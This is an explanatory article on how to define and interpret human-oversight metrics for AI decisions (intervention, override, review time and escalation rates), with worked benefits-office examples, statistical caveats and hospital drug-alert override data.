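# Measuring human oversight of AI by type of decision: intervention rate, override rate, time-to-review and escalation frequency

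## What the four metrics count

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor a system and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Adding a reviewer to a procedure is easy, so organisations that want to show that their reviewers actually review often use metrics, of which four are common. The intervention rate is how often a person steps in at all, and the override rate is how often a reviewer rejects the system's output. Time-to-review is how long the review takes. Escalation frequency is how often a case moves from the system to a person, or from a reviewer to someone more senior.

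All four metrics record what people did, but judging whether those people were right requires separate evidence. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks organisations to check rejection rates, reasons and review times, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, so somebody has to read the cases as well.

### One decision and its log

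Suppose a city uses a system that checks housing benefit claims and proposes to grant or refuse each one. The claim below is invented, but it follows an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. In that example, a welfare system should hand a claim to a person when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared.

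| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | System proposes refusal: payroll record conflicts with declared income |
| 09:00:00 | System sends the case to the caseworkers' queue |
| 14:20:00 | Caseworker opens the case |
| 14:20:40 | Caseworker opens the payslips |
| 14:23:10 | Caseworker opens the payroll record |
| 14:26:30 | Caseworker grants the claim. Reason: the payroll record is from a job that ended in March |
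| 14:27:00 | Caseworker refers the grant to a team leader for signature |
| 16:05:00 | Team leader opens the case |
| 16:09:00 | Team leader confirms the grant |

The claim waited 5 hours and 20 minutes before anyone looked at it, and the caseworker then had it open for 6 minutes and 30 seconds. The caseworker replaced a refusal with a grant, which is an override and therefore also an intervention. There were two escalations, as the system passed the claim to the caseworker and the caseworker passed it to the team leader.

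The team leader's four-minute review is easy to miscount, because in agreeing with the caseworker the team leader disagreed with the system. A database query that treats every "confirm" as acceptance of the system's output would count one override in these two reviews, although both people rejected the system's refusal.

The entries in the middle of the log matter too. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri asks whether organisations can demonstrate what oversight looked like, not just that it took place. A log with only the 09:00 and 14:26 entries would not show whether the caseworker opened the payslips.

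The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. Its audit toolkit, *Human review*, also mentions the considerations behind the reviewer's final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would have reviewers document a reason when they agree as well. That seems right, because if only disagreement requires typing, agreeing takes less effort, which pushes the override rate down.

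### The formulas

"Time-to-review" is ambiguous, since it could mean the five hours or the six minutes. It has to be split into waiting time (from output to opening) and review duration (from opening to decision). Escalation needs a similar split by who does the escalating. That gives six figures, each of them the numerator divided by the denominator:

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
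| Intervention rate | Decisions in which a person stops, corrects, takes over from or reverses the system | All decisions the system makes |
| Override rate | Reviewed outputs that the reviewer rejects or replaces with a different decision | All reviewed outputs |
| Mean waiting time | Total time from output to opening | Cases opened |
| Mean review duration | Total time from opening to decision | Cases opened and decided |
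| Escalation frequency, system to person | Cases the system hands to a person | All cases the system processes |
| Escalation frequency, reviewer upward | Cases that reviewers pass to someone with more authority | All cases reviewed |

For a system that runs continuously, such as a vehicle, actions or hours of running take the place of decisions in the intervention rate.

Overrides are only one kind of intervention. A clerk who halts a print run of decision letters because the address file is corrupt has intervened without judging the decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also counts changing a system's inputs as an intervention, which complicates the override rate. Suppose the caseworker deletes the stale payroll record and runs the system again, and it now proposes a grant instead of a refusal. If the caseworker accepts the grant,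 the log records an acceptance even though a person changed the outcome.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines intervention even more broadly, to include flagging a case, escalating it, and retraining or redesigning the system. An organisation using this definition would count escalated cases twice if it added its intervention rate to its escalation frequency. Retraining does not fit any per-decision count. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's clinical lead suspends an AI tool for certain conditions. This single act may be the most consequential intervention of the year, but it does not override any individual output.

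### Choices that move the figures

Most disagreements about how to define an override rate are about the denominator. In an invented month at the same benefits office, the system processes 1,000 claims, sends 400 to caseworkers and decides the other 600 automatically. Caseworkers open 380 of the 400. The other 20 stay in the queue until a deadline passes and the system's proposals take effect. Of the 380 proposals they open, caseworkers reverse 38, keep the grant but change the amount in 19, and accept 323.

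| Counting rule | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals among opened cases | 38 / 380 | 10% |
| Reversals and changed amounts among opened cases | 57 / 380 | 15% |
| Reversals among cases sent for review | 38 / 400 | 9.5% |
| Reversals among all decisions | 38 / 1,000 | 3.8% |

The caseworkers are the same in each of these rows. The 3.8% measures how often a person reversed the system's decision, but it is a poor measure of how the caseworkers review, because they never saw 600 of the claims. If staff also stopped three of the 600 letters because of the address file, the intervention rate would be (38 + 19 + 3) / 1,000, or 6%.

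The 19 changed amounts are partial edits, and the rule for counting them needs to be set in advance. One workable rule counts every edit as an intervention, but as an override only if it changes the decision itself. Whether the amount is part of the decision depends on the task. If a system drafts text, counting every edit as an override could push the override rate close to 100% through punctuation changes alone.

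Cases that nobody opened distort the override rate more, because software may record them as approvals. A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar problem. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager reads the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An override rate would include each of them as a reviewed output that the reviewer agreed with. A single pooled rate would therefore combine the green candidates, who got a real review, with the red ones, who did not.

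Batches cause a similar problem for review duration. If a caseworker ticks forty refusals and presses "confirm" once, all forty decisions share a timestamp, and the analyst must either divide the session time evenly or assign nearly all of it to one case. An even division can misstate how long the caseworker spent on each case. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, an average of just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the places where they expected the AI to be weak, so the 15-second average does not reflect how they divided their time.

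Idle time can instead make the recorded review time too long. The benefit log has no entries between 14:23:10 and 14:26:30, when the caseworker may have been reading the payroll record or away from the desk. A few long gaps can raise the mean considerably. Nineteen reviews of two minutes and one case left open for 62 minutes have a mean of five minutes but a median of two, which is a good reason to report the median. Some software stops the clock after a period without mouse or keyboard activity, but this also excludes time spent reading a long document without touching either.

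*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers models that score loan applicants and recommend approval above a cutoff. It recommends tracking two override rates, each with its own denominator. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cutoff whom the bank declined, and the low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cutoff whom the bank approved.

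Some banks had replaced the single cutoff with a band, say from 190 to 210, and sent everyone inside it to an analyst. They left those applicants out of the override figures, on the view that the model had made no recommendation to override. The OCC called this inappropriate because decisions within the band are important evidence of how well the model assesses marginal applicants. It told banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cutoff for counting, so an applicant with a score of 200 whom an analyst approves becomes a low-side override. The same objection applies to any system that refers uncertain cases to people, and an organisation can lower its override rate just by widening the band if it leaves those cases out of the count.

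### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

The formulas fit best where a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as in the benefits office. Every output sent for approval should get a reviewer, so the override rate has an obvious denominator, and the waiting time is the claimant's delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this arrangement as the strongest and slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

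A person who watches a running system has no queue of cases to review, so override rate and review duration mostly don't apply. That leaves the intervention rate and the reaction time when something goes wrong. The intervention rate depends heavily on the unit used to count it. If a software agent takes ten steps to finish a task and a person stops it once, the rate is 10% per step and 100% per task. The choice of unit matters in practice for such agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

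A lack of interventions is also hard to interpret. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was, according to the EDPS, watching a television show on a phone. Until the crash, an intervention log would have looked the same as an alert driver's log in a car that was driving well.

Reviewers who check decisions afterwards usually check only a sample. An override then reverses a decision that has already affected someone, and time-to-review becomes the period during which an error goes uncorrected. The EDPS points out that harm may be done before anyone finds the mistake, and errors outside the sample may never surface. It also recommends sampling high-risk and low-confidence decisions more intensively. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the override rate in such a sample will probably be higher than the rate for all decisions, so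 an analyst has to weight the cases back to their real proportions before quoting a general figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that after-the-fact review needs a record of what the system did, and that a record of its predictions is not enough.

### High and low override rates

Bank supervisors long treated a high override rate as a warning about the model. Guidance issued jointly by the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, widely known as SR 11-7, describes overrides as cases in which expert users have "ignored, altered, or reversed" a model's output. This covers more than reversals, since "altered" includes partial edits. According to the guidance, overrides indicate that the model has limits or is not performing as intended, and the model often needs revision or redevelopment if the override rate is high or if overriding consistently improves on its results.

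The second of those conditions requires banks to find out how the overridden cases turned out, so even here the rate was not meant to be used alone. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC had been more suspicious of the reviewers. It sorted overrides into those that follow a bank policy, those based on information the model lacks, and those based on "gut feeling", and it wanted the results of each tracked. A policy override need not mean that the model erred. The OCC also accepted that rates might rise temporarily when a bank moves from human judgment to a scoring system, and that a reasonable level depends on the product and the model's purpose. It told examiners to look closely at overrides for signs of discrimination, because overrides bring personal discretion back into a standardised process. A high rate can therefore come from a bad model or from reviewers whose overrides make decisions worse.

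Neither document is still in force. On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds both the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin. The replacement text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops the passage on overrides. It covers user feedback and monitoring, and provides that a model that no longer performs as expected may need redevelopment, adjustment or "overlays" (corrections on top of its output). It is expressly non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. People still cite SR 11-7 for the idea that many overrides mean a poor model. The reasoning holds up, but it is no longer part of US supervisory guidance.

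Low rates are the newer concern. By 2019 the ICO was asking for monitoring reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO warned that these reviewers' decisions might legally count as solely automated. Both conditions matter because reviewers should also routinely agree with a good system. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. The EDPS says this figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was.

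The main psychological reason to doubt a low override rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests for approval, also lowers the override rate, even if the reviewer doesn't particularly trust the machine.

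Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to depart from the system. Training those advisers to think critically would not have raised the override rate much.

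The override rate does not show which of these explanations is true, because it combines the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override (the catch rate) with the share of correct outputs that they override (the false override rate). A direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant outputs known to be wrong or dangerous (seeded errors) in the review queue. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. The ICO's toolkit lists a related option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

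### High and low values of the other metrics

An intervention rate may be high because the system is weak, conditions are difficult or the operator is nervous, and it may be low because the system is reliable or the supervisor is distracted.

A short review can result from an easy case or a practised reviewer as well as from inattention. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence, so the same duration can be ample for one task and far too short for the other. Long reviews can also miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks, which add to review time, when they needed tests that would have exposed the particular fault.

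How often a system escalates cases to people depends heavily on how well it picks those cases, as well as on its accuracy. In another study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, however, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A system may escalate few cases because it is competent, or because it has no mechanism for detecting when it can't handle a case. The EDPS warns deployers not to assume that a system has such a mechanism.

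How often reviewers escalate depends more on the workplace. They may escalate often because cases are hard, rules are vague or they fear being blamed. They may escalate rarely because they have the skill and authority to decide, or because their team leader takes days to answer and dislikes being asked.

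## How a system-wide figure hides differences between decision types

A single override rate for a whole system averages over decisions that may have little in common. At a benefits office, the same software might check addresses and refuse claims, and caseworkers may be good at spotting errors in the address checks but poor at spotting them in the refusals. Address checks and refusals are two decision types, or categories of decisions that share a task, a level of difficulty and similar stakes. Gaps between types occur in practice, for example among hospital drug alerts and among the requests that coding agents put to their users, but invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

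### The override-rate formula

Suppose caseworkers review N outputs, and a share e of them is wrong. They override a share h of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and a share f of the correct ones (the false override rate). The wrong outputs then produce e × h × N overrides and the correct outputs produce (1 − e) × f × N. Adding these and dividing by N gives:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

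A log of decisions shows the override rate, but not how often the system is wrong or how accurately reviewers judge its outputs. An override rate of 2.4% fits a system that is wrong 2.4% of the time, with reviewers who catch every error and never reject a correct output. It fits equally well a system that is wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers who catch a tenth of the errors and reject 0.5% of the correct outputs. Research on AI advice, such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), calls accepting wrong outputs over-reliance and rejecting correct ones under-reliance.

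Suppose the benefits office now reviews 9,000 routine checks and 1,000 refusals. For routine checks, e is 1% and h is 80%. For refusals, e is 20% and h is 10%. For both, f is 0.5%.

| | Routine checks | Refusals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Wrong outputs that caseworkers override | 72 | 20 | 92 |
| Correct outputs that caseworkers override | 45 | 4 | 49 |
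| Override rate | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Errors that pass | 18 | 180 | 198 |

Refusals are a tenth of the work but account for 91% of the errors that get through. If caseworkers stopped catching wrong refusals, the overall override rate would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%, which most managers would attribute to chance.

Splitting the override rate by type helps, but it doesn't show what share of errors caseworkers catch. They miss nine in ten wrong refusals, yet they override refusals almost twice as often as routine checks, so a manager with only the two override rates might conclude that refusals get closer scrutiny. To detect the problem, the office needs the catch rate for refusals, which it can measure by planting known errors among them.

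With h and f in hand, the formula also runs backwards:

e = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

For refusals this gives (2.4 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5), or 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same algebra, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the scores one AI system gives another's output. The method fails when h equals f, because reviewers then reject the same share of outputs however many are wrong.

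The estimate is also badly wrong when h comes from a different decision type. Suppose the office seeds errors only among routine checks, because those errors are easy to write, and applies the resulting 80% to all decisions. It would then estimate about 110 wrong outputs in 10,000 (1.1%), when there are 290.

Appeals can also reveal wrong refusals, but only some of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. Appeals also miss some types of error almost completely, such as overpayments, which claimants have little reason to complain about.

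### Changes of mix, and averages of time

A system-wide rate can move in the opposite direction to the rate for every decision type. This can happen in an office that handles easy and hard decisions when the easy ones become a larger share of the total.

| | Easy type | Hard type | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 5,000 cases, 2% overridden | 5,000 cases, 20% overridden | 1,100 / 10,000 = 11% |
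| Month two | 9,000 cases, 3% overridden | 1,000 cases, 25% overridden | 520 / 10,000 = 5.2% |

Reviewers rejected a larger share of the system's output in both decision types, yet the overall rejection rate fell by more than half. This effect, called Simpson's paradox, can occur even with accurate counts when volume shifts towards the type with the lower rate, as happens when an organisation sends more routine work through review.

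One remedy is to hold the mix of decision types constant. Applying month two's rates to month one's volumes gives (150 + 1,250) / 10,000, or 14%, up from 11% in month one. The rise could mean that the system got worse or that reviewers got better at catching errors it was already making.

Review duration has the same problem. If 900 routine reviews take 90 seconds each and 100 complex ones take 20 seconds each, the mean is 83,000 / 1,000, or 83 seconds. An alarm for averages below 30 seconds would not trigger, although every complex case was reviewed in less time than that. The median protects well against outliers such as a case left open over lunch, but here it is 90 seconds and hides the short reviews. The share of reviews under 30 seconds, 10%, reveals them, but only a breakdown by type shows that they were all complex cases.

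### Measured catch rates and false override rates

Experimenters can measure h and f directly because they know which outputs are wrong. In *Misplaced Trust*, an early example that predates the current generation of AI, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults two kinds of picture question. Participants had to say which of two similar animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, a photograph showed, or which of two photographs contained more people. Image-recognition models supplied real recommendations, and the researchers picked the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the correct ones.

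| Task | h | f | Override rate from the formula, with e at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 21.9% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Crowds | 35.4% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

The last column necessarily matches the disagreement the researchers recorded, because the formula is true by definition. f was nearly the same for the two tasks, but h differed by 13.5 percentage points. Suresh and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may explain the gap. Without a recommendation, people got 71.9% of the crowd questions right and 58.7% of the animal questions.

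Half of the recommendations in that study were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. If the same participants, with the same h and f, reviewed a system that was wrong 10% of the time, they would override 11.4% of its recommendations, and three quarters of those overrides would reject correct recommendations. Assuming that h and f stay the same is fairly generous, because people may well look less carefully when errors are rare.

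More recent experiments with clinicians give higher figures for both rates. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, AI recommendations for a series of fictional patients. The clinicians rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and 112 of 680 correct ones, so h was 50% and f was 16.5%. Half of the clinicians had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted the 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Without those cases, h is 48% and f is 13%.

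A reviewer can also catch an error without correcting it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer in only 28.9% of cases. Their overrides would count towards the catch rate, although most replaced one wrong answer with another.

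Some published figures look like catch rates but have a different denominator. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. When a person's first judgment differed from the AI's, the person kept it 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, and switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right. The 80% leaves out every case in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but the person disagreed with a wrong AI in only 13% of all cases. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them, as the paper's model assumes, the catch rate h is 0.80 × 13 / 23, or about 45%. By the same reasoning, f is 0.66 × 21 / 77, or about 18%.

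People and AI systems often make the same mistakes, which limits how much closer attention can help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had an AI suggest diagnoses even when the physician could not see them. After statistical adjustment, the physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when it was visible and 38.8% when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically conclusive. Still, physicians often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, which suggests that a good part of what looks like deference to the AI comes from the difficulty of the case.

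Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones from how ready they are to reject anything. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the benefits example d′ is 3.4 for routine checks and 1.3 for refusals. For the 2020 study it comes to about 0.5 for animals and 0.9 for crowds. Berger and colleagues found stark differences between their datasets in both discrimination and readiness to reject. A catch rate from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, even with the same kind of reviewer.

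### When the system gets worse during the work

The error rate of a single decision type can also change over time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians notice such changes. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

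One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance, and in the last stage the group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the failure was more abrupt than most real ones. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage.

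The accuracy figures put rough bounds on h and f. At 0% reliability, the physicians could be correct only by overriding the AI, so they caught at least 58% of its errors. At 90% reliability, they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have failed to follow at least a tenth of its correct answers. If h had been 58% and f 10% throughout, the override rate would have risen from about 15% to 58%. Someone reviewing a log of heart-sound decisions could therefore have detected a failure that few of the physicians reported.

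The collapse would have been much harder to see in a hospital-wide figure. If heart sounds made up 2% of the AI outputs that staff reviewed, it would have raised the hospital's overall override rate by less than one percentage point. Neely reports that the trial's researchers favour organisation-level controls, which can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual reviewer sees. Those controls would have to track each type of decision separately to detect a failure like this one.

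### Choosing the decision types

Based on the formula, one test of any proposed split is whether e, h, f or the cost of an error is likely to differ between the two halves. Five characteristics of a decision often affect these values.

Decisions differ first by task, because checking an address requires different evidence from judging whether someone's income has changed. They also differ in stakes, since a refusal that leaves a family without rent money is more serious than a small change in the amount. Reversibility is related to stakes but separate, as the office can correct an underpayment the following week, while an eviction that follows a wrong refusal may be permanent.

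Difficulty matters because people are worse at recognising bad advice on hard cases. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but that this gap narrowed on the cases they rated as harder. The system's confidence can matter for a similar reason. In the 2020 animal task, participants rejected 28.4% of the wrong recommendations when the model had given low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals, but only 15.4% when nothing looked unusual. An average over all errors would therefore overstate how often participants caught the confident ones.

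An analyst should assign each decision's type from facts that exist before the review begins. If "complex" means any case that took a caseworker more than five minutes, no complex case can have a short review, so time-to-review cannot reveal rushed reviews of complex cases. The number of documents in the file or the legal ground for refusal would be a better basis. Fixing the types in advance also stops anyone from redefining them later to hide an awkward figure.

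The mix of reviewers can distort a comparison as much as the mix of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports results by experience level for the 2023 mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. A department that gives its hardest scans to its most senior staff could find a higher catch rate on hard scans than on easy ones, even though hard scans are no easier to check.

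### Small types and wide intervals

Every split leaves fewer cases in each group. With three levels for each of the five characteristics, there are 243 possible types, and 10,000 reviews spread evenly would give each about 41. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes how people evaluating AI models usually drop small groups from the analysis or merge them into a catch-all such as "other", whose members may have little in common. This is risky for oversight because rare decision types can have the highest stakes.

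Suppose reviewers override nothing in 60 reviews of some type. If the true override rate is p and the reviews are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60. At p = 5% that chance is 4.6%, so a true rate of about 5% is only just ruled out at the usual 95% level. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/n after n reviews without an override, so lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 such reviews. The real uncertainty is often larger because the reviews are not independent, for example when one tired caseworker does all 60.

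The common textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is unreliable here. For zero overrides in 60 reviews, it runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually far too narrow for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the mathematics is the same for override rates. The Wilson interval is better and hardly harder to calculate. For one override in 60 reviews, it runs from 0.3% to 8.9%.

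Catch rates need even more care because their sample size includes only the wrong outputs. Cusacovich and colleagues ran 260 simulated consultations, but only 51 had a wrong AI suggestion that the physician could see. Physicians adopted 29 of those suggestions, or 56.9%, with an interval from 43.3% to 69.5%. The catch rate could therefore be from about 31% to 57%.

This affects where to put seeded errors. If the benefits office spreads 100 of them in proportion to volume, 90 go into routine checks and 10 into refusals. If caseworkers catch one of those 10, the Wilson interval for the catch rate on refusals runs from 2% to 40%. With 50 seeded refusals and five catches, it narrows to between 4% and 21%, which is enough to show that something is badly wrong with the review of refusals.

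A zero override rate is not evidence that errors are rare, however large the sample, because a check that misses every error also produces a rate of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations. The interval for the gate's flagging rate had an upper bound of only 3.7%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

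The checker there was an AI judge. It often described the defects in its notes, but the gate stopped a conversation only for a technical failure or a broken hard rule, regardless of the judge's assessments. Human reviewers can produce the same pattern if they notice errors but have no practical way to override them.

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate rates and one total. It pulls the estimate for each decision type with few reviews towards the overall rate. A simple version adds imaginary reviews, with overrides at the overall rate. For example, if a type has 5 overrides in 20 reviews (25%) and the overall rate is 5%, adding 80 imaginary reviews, 4 of them overrides, gives 9 overrides in 100 reviews, or 9%. The imaginary reviews affect the estimate less as real reviews accumulate.

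Medical statisticians use more refined versions of this method to estimate treatment effects in subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers trials with roughly 10 to 30 subgroups, a plausible number of decision types. However, pooling assumes the types are somewhat alike. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which concerns school test results, reports that heavy pooling increases the error for very small groups when they truly differ from the data used to support them. If the true override rate in the example is 25%, the 9% estimate hides an outlier that the split was meant to find. It therefore makes sense to pool types with similar tasks and stakes, to keep a high-stakes type separate even if its interval is very wide, and to show the raw counts beside any pooled estimate. Collecting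 several months of data also narrows the interval, but it delays the discovery of problems.

### Weighting by harm

Boards and regulators will often want one number anyway. An average by volume gives each routine check the same weight as each refusal, for no particular reason. In the benefits example, caseworkers caught 92 of 290 errors, or 32%. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong routine check, the weighted catch rate is (72 + 10 × 20) / (90 + 10 × 200), or 13%. The lower figure better reflects how much harm the reviews prevent, provided that an override corrects the decision.

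False overrides also do harm, and a target that rewards only catching flaws encourages reviewers to reject everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines this trade-off for AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Out of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the overseers missed 1.4% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 39% of the sound ones. When they also received a detailed record of how the work was done, they missed none but wrongly flagged 60%. If misses and false alarms count equally, the total rises from 202 errors to 300. The detailed record is worth using only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

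That ratio might be reasonable for refusals that lead to eviction and absurd for address checks, so each decision type needs its own. People will disagree about these ratios, such as how many delayed payments equal one wrongful refusal. An organisation that reports a weighted total should therefore also publish the weights and the separate rates, so that readers can apply their own weights.

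## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals began measuring overrides by type of decision in the early 2000s, well before most organisations had AI decisions to oversee. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and may display a warning, which the doctor can usually dismiss. Researchers have counted and timed these dismissals, and have had clinicians review patients' records to judge whether the dismissals were reasonable.

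### How a prescribing system warns a doctor

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the practices' prescribing software checked it against the drugs the patient was already taking, using about 5,000 rules on pairs of drugs that interact. The hospital group had taken these rules from commercial databases and reviewed them in a committee.

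If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the warning, and all overrides came from this group. To override, the doctor had to choose a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor as recommended". Less serious interactions produced a notice that did not interrupt the doctor.

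The same system gave renal alerts for patients whose kidneys clear drugs slowly. It estimated kidney function from age, weight and a blood test (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*). If the estimate was below 50 millilitres per minute, the system changed the suggested dose or frequency and linked to alternative drugs.

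Many prescribing systems work from fixed rules like these, so drug alerts are more of a precedent for AI oversight than an example of it. However, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) includes messages from predictive models in its definition of an alert.

Here the doctor also proposes the decision and the software checks it, the reverse of the benefits office, where the software proposed and a caseworker checked. An override still means that a person rejects the software's output, but the decision that goes ahead is the person's original one. A high override rate is therefore worrying, because it may mean that the safety check changes nothing. When people check an AI's decisions, a low rate raises that concern instead.

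### Renal and allergy alerts

Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts from about two million outpatient medication orders between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and clinicians then judged whether each override in a sample of 600 was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, lists these results by alert type. The last column below is each override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the clinicians judged inappropriate.

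| Alert type | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Renal | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Preferred substitute available | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |

Prescribers overrode renal and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but far more of the renal overrides were wrong. If the sampled overrides were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 69 of every 100 renal alerts and 6 of every 100 allergy alerts.

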